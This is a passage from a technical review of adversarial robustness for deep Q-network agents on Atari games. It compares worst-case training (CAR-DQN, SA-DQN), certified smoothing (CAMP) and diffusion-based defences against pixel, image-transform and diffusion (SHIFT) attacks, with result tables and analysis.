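CAR-DQN computes its target from the unaltered next picture, as SVEA does, but it searches for the worst altered copy instead of drawing one at random. If the target is 2.98 and the network estimates 2.90, 3.00, 2.95 and 2.30 for four nearby pictures, the average error is 0.20 and the largest is 0.68. CAR-DQN uses only the picture with the estimate of 2.30 for the update. As in DrQ, its loss covers only the action that the agent took, while SA-DQN's penalty compares all actions.

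Li and colleagues tested agents on four Atari games, using single 84 by 84 frames instead of stacks of four. The l-infinity limit was 1/255, so each pixel could change by at most one grey level. All the robust agents started from the same trained DQN and trained for another 4.5 million steps while the limit rose gradually from zero. The table gives the clean return, followed by the lower of the returns under two attacks, ten-step PGD and a method that minimizes the probability of the best action. "Search" and "bounds" are the two ways of approximating the worst picture.

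| Training | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0, −21.0 | 33.9, 0.0 | 1,317.2, 0.0 | 41,492, 0 |
| SA-DQN, search | 21.0, 21.0 | 33.6, 21.1 | 1,248.8, 965.8 | 33,380, 20,482 |
| SA-DQN, bounds | 21.0, 21.0 | 30.0, 30.0 | 1,236.0, 1,232.2 | 46,372, 44,960 |
| CAR-DQN, search | 21.0, 21.0 | 34.0, 33.7 | 1,307.0, 1,242.6 | 49,700, 43,286 |
| CAR-DQN, bounds | 21.0, 21.0 | 33.3, 33.2 | 1,356.0, 1,356.5 | 49,500, 48,050 |

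Training on the worst case works within this limit. The attacks reduced ordinary DQN to or near the lowest possible score on every game, while CAR-DQN with bounds lost at most 3% of its score.

Another of their comparisons on Road Runner shows that most of the protection comes from searching for the worst picture near each stored one. With the ordinary loss, averaged over the batch, the return was 43,795 without an attack and 0 with one. When they kept the average but used the worst nearby pictures, the returns were 40,890 and 36,740. Giving more weight to the stored steps with the largest errors raised them to 49,500 and 48,050, so the weighting mainly improves performance in general.

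Li and colleagues also proved that, on about 95% to 98.5% of frames, no allowed change would alter the action chosen by the agents trained with bounds. Such a high rate doesn't guarantee a high return under attack. When Qu and colleagues attacked a DQN on Breakout, altering about 1% of the frames removed nearly all its points. CAR-DQN trained by search kept most of its return under attack, even though its actions could be proved safe on 0% of frames. This is possible because failing to prove that an action is safe doesn't mean that a harmful change exists.

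The assumption about best actions is reasonable for changes of one grey step, because Atari screens with different best actions nearly always differ by more than that. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the work in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. They replace the assumption with a restriction on the attacker, who may show only observations with the same best action as the true one. They argue that this restriction hardly changes the problem in complex tasks. It could change the problem a great deal if the attacker can set a few pixels to any value, because that can move the ball in Pong to the other side of the paddle.

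### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness relies on a proof rather than a search for attacks. The most common approach for whole games is smoothing, which adds random noise to the agent's images during both training and play. The noise makes the effect of a small deliberate change less reliable and puts a mathematical limit on its size.

Wang and colleagues calculate their guarantee as follows:

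1. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation and let the agent play 10,000 games.
2. For each possible return C, they calculate a lower limit P on the probability that a noisy game reaches it.
3. They reduce P to allow for an attacker. If the attacker's total l2 budget for the game is τ, the probability of reaching C is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
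4. They combine these probabilities into a lower bound on the average return.

Suppose the agent wins at least 95% of its noisy games and σ is 25.5 grey levels. Against an attacker with a budget of 25.5, the guaranteed win rate is Φ(1.645 − 1) = 74%. If the budget doubles to 51, it falls to 36%.

The guarantee covers every attack within the budget, including ones nobody has invented yet and ones that adapt during the game. However, it applies only to a DQN with noise added to its pictures. It covers the average over many games, so some games can still go badly. Because it is based on a sample of games, it holds only at a chosen confidence level.

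Training on noise alone often gives only a weak certificate. CAMP, proposed by Wang and colleagues, uses an extra loss to widen the action gap on noisy observations. Adding this loss to the ordinary Q-learning loss made the network overestimate its Q-values, so they train two networks. The first learns Q-values in the usual way, and the second learns to imitate the first network's actions while widening the gap. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task with four numbers as input, CAMP at best doubled the guaranteed return. The gains on Atari were smaller, and the training time for Pong rose from 12.7 to 27.9 GPU hours.

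None of these Atari results covers a full-range change to a single pixel. Turning one pixel from black to white has an l2 size of 255 grey levels, while the largest budget for which Wang and colleagues report a gain is 102. More games would not extend the guarantee to 255, because with σ at 25.5 and that budget, an agent with a 95% win rate has a guaranteed win rate of less than one in a quadrillion. CAR-DQN's limit is one grey step, which is 1/255 of the change from black to white.

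CAR-DQN and CAMP are also hard to rank against each other. Changing every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame by one grey step has an l2 size of √7,056 = 84. Doing this on two frames brings the total to 119, which exceeds CAMP's limit of 102, while CAR-DQN's attackers could do it on every frame. But CAMP's return is proved, whereas CAR-DQN's returns were measured under particular attacks.

Other certificates differ in what they measure. *CROP* (2021) gives lower bounds on the total reward for smoothed policies. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) extends certificates from l2 to l1 changes, which suit an attacker who concentrates on a few pixels. Its l0 certificate counts altered actions rather than altered pixels. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) certifies a measure that gives extra weight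 to bad outcomes, but it does not cover l0 changes. An l1 or l2 certificate could in principle cover a full-range change to one pixel, but it would need to guarantee a useful return at a budget of at least 255 grey levels.

### Brightness, blur and movement after adversarial training

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that adversarial training can make agents worse at handling ordinary image changes.

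Shifting the picture by one pixel along each axis reduced an ordinary double DQN's score on Bank Heist to 13, and rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees reduced the score to 2. On Pong, a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other gave a score of −21, the lowest possible. These direct tests on trained Atari agents show that a DQN can fail completely after a shift much smaller than the four pixels that DrQ uses in training.

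Korkmaz then applied the same changes to SA-DQN and to RADIAL, which calculates the possible range of each action's Q-value and penalizes overlap between the ranges. In the table, 0 means the score did not drop and 1 means it fell to the minimum. "Perspective" is a slight tilt of the picture, and "compression" adds the distortion found in heavily compressed images.

| Change | Bank Heist: ordinary, SA-DQN, RADIAL | Pong: ordinary, SA-DQN, RADIAL |
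|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971, 0.881, 0.959 | 0.996, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Compression | 0.984, 0.960, 1.0 | 0.962, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Perspective | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.996, 0.992, 1.0 |
| Blur | 0.983, 0.003, 0.985 | 1.0, 0.805, 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.0, 1.0, 0.992 | 0.99, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Shift | 0.989, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |

These results don't show that adversarial training made agents more fragile, because nearly every agent failed nearly every test and had little room to do worse. The largest difference favored SA-DQN, which was barely affected by blur on Bank Heist, while the ordinary agent was ruined. Korkmaz chose the strengths of the changes to break ordinary agents, so the tests are a poor way to compare how strong a change each agent can withstand.

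Better evidence comes from tests that vary the strength of the change. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by 3.1 to 20 grey levels, the adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed, while the ordinary agent was almost unaffected. Ordinary training also did better over a wide range of strengths in similar tests with contrast, rotation and compression. Training an agent to withstand a change of one grey level doesn't guarantee that it will withstand three, but it is surprising that it does worse than an agent with no such training.

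Korkmaz suggests that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, whereas a brightness change affects the picture evenly, so training against fine detail may leave the network more exposed to broad changes. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the limit on perturbations, which also allows an even brightness change of one step. The experiment also doesn't rule out side effects of the specific training losses, such as a different scale of weights in the first layer.

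In a partial reply, Sun and colleagues argue that rotating or shifting a picture doesn't change what it means for the game, so a good defence can undo it. They tested DP-DQN, which uses a diffusion model to clean up observations before a cautious policy chooses the action. On Freeway, it scored 27.2 with the picture rotated by one degree and 26.8 with it shifted by one pixel, compared with 30.0 under PGD at 1/255. Both changes did some harm, but DP-DQN didn't collapse as the other agents did. This result supports only diffusion-based defences, not SA-DQN or RADIAL.

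Training could perhaps combine random shifts with worst-case changes, since DrQ's range of shifts already includes the movements that made these agents fail. It would shift each image at random, then search for the worst small change to the shifted image. No published result shows whether a DQN could still learn well under both.

### Pictures with a different meaning

Sun and colleagues also tested defended agents against SHIFT, their diffusion-based attack. The version in the table replaces every frame with a false screen based on the true history of the game. Doom is a three-dimensional shooting game, and AirSim is a driving simulator. DMBP is another defence that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true screen.

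| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 | 1.2 | −354.0 | 9.8 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | 19.4 | −375.0 | 5.4 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | 10.2 | −335.0 | 0.9 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | 21.8 | −116.4 | 18.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | 22.0 | −184.8 | 20.8 |

They say the attack breaks all known defences and cuts returns by more than half. This is true of most of the results, but not all. On Freeway, SA-DQN scored 19.4, which is 43% below the ordinary agent's clean score. When the attack replaced only a quarter of the frames, SA-DQN scored 27.6 on Freeway and 62.2 on Doom.

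In Freeway, an agent that always walks forward, regardless of traffic, can probably also score around 20. SA-DQN may therefore have kept its score by largely ignoring the false cars rather than by recognizing them as false. A tester could check this by including an agent that always walks forward.

CAR-DQN did worse than SA-DQN on Freeway and AirSim, although it had done better in the tests that limited pixel changes to one grey step. Good results under such small changes evidently don't predict how an agent will handle an image of a different situation.

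### When the picture no longer shows the right action

Whether a Q-network should withstand such changes depends on what information the altered picture still contains. Suppose moving left is worth 1 when the ball is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. If the attacker can make either situation look exactly like the other, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5 whatever the picture shows, so training against this attacker would teach the network to ignore the ball.

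An agent can still work out the correct action after a small brightness change or a shift of the whole image, as long as everything important stays in view. The same is true when each pixel changes by one grey level. It is therefore fair to call a DQN brittle when it fails under these changes.

An attack that changes only a few pixels may or may not remove information the player needs. Adding a dot leaves the real ball visible, and a careful player might tell the two apart because only the real one moves like a ball across the four stacked frames. Deleting a two-pixel ball from all four frames leaves the player no ball to track. Both attacks count as equally small under a limit based only on the number of changed pixels, so a fair test should report attacks that add dots separately from those that hide or move an object.

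A longer history can help an agent if the false frames don't fit with earlier ones. The diffusion defences used four previous steps and generally kept more of their scores than the other agents, but they still lost much of them. Sun and colleagues also built a second version of SHIFT that makes each false frame follow believably from the last false one. Against DP-DQN on Freeway, it lowered the score to 10.6, compared with 21.8 for the first version. An agent that sees only these frames has no inconsistency to detect, although a single true frame from another camera could reveal the attack.
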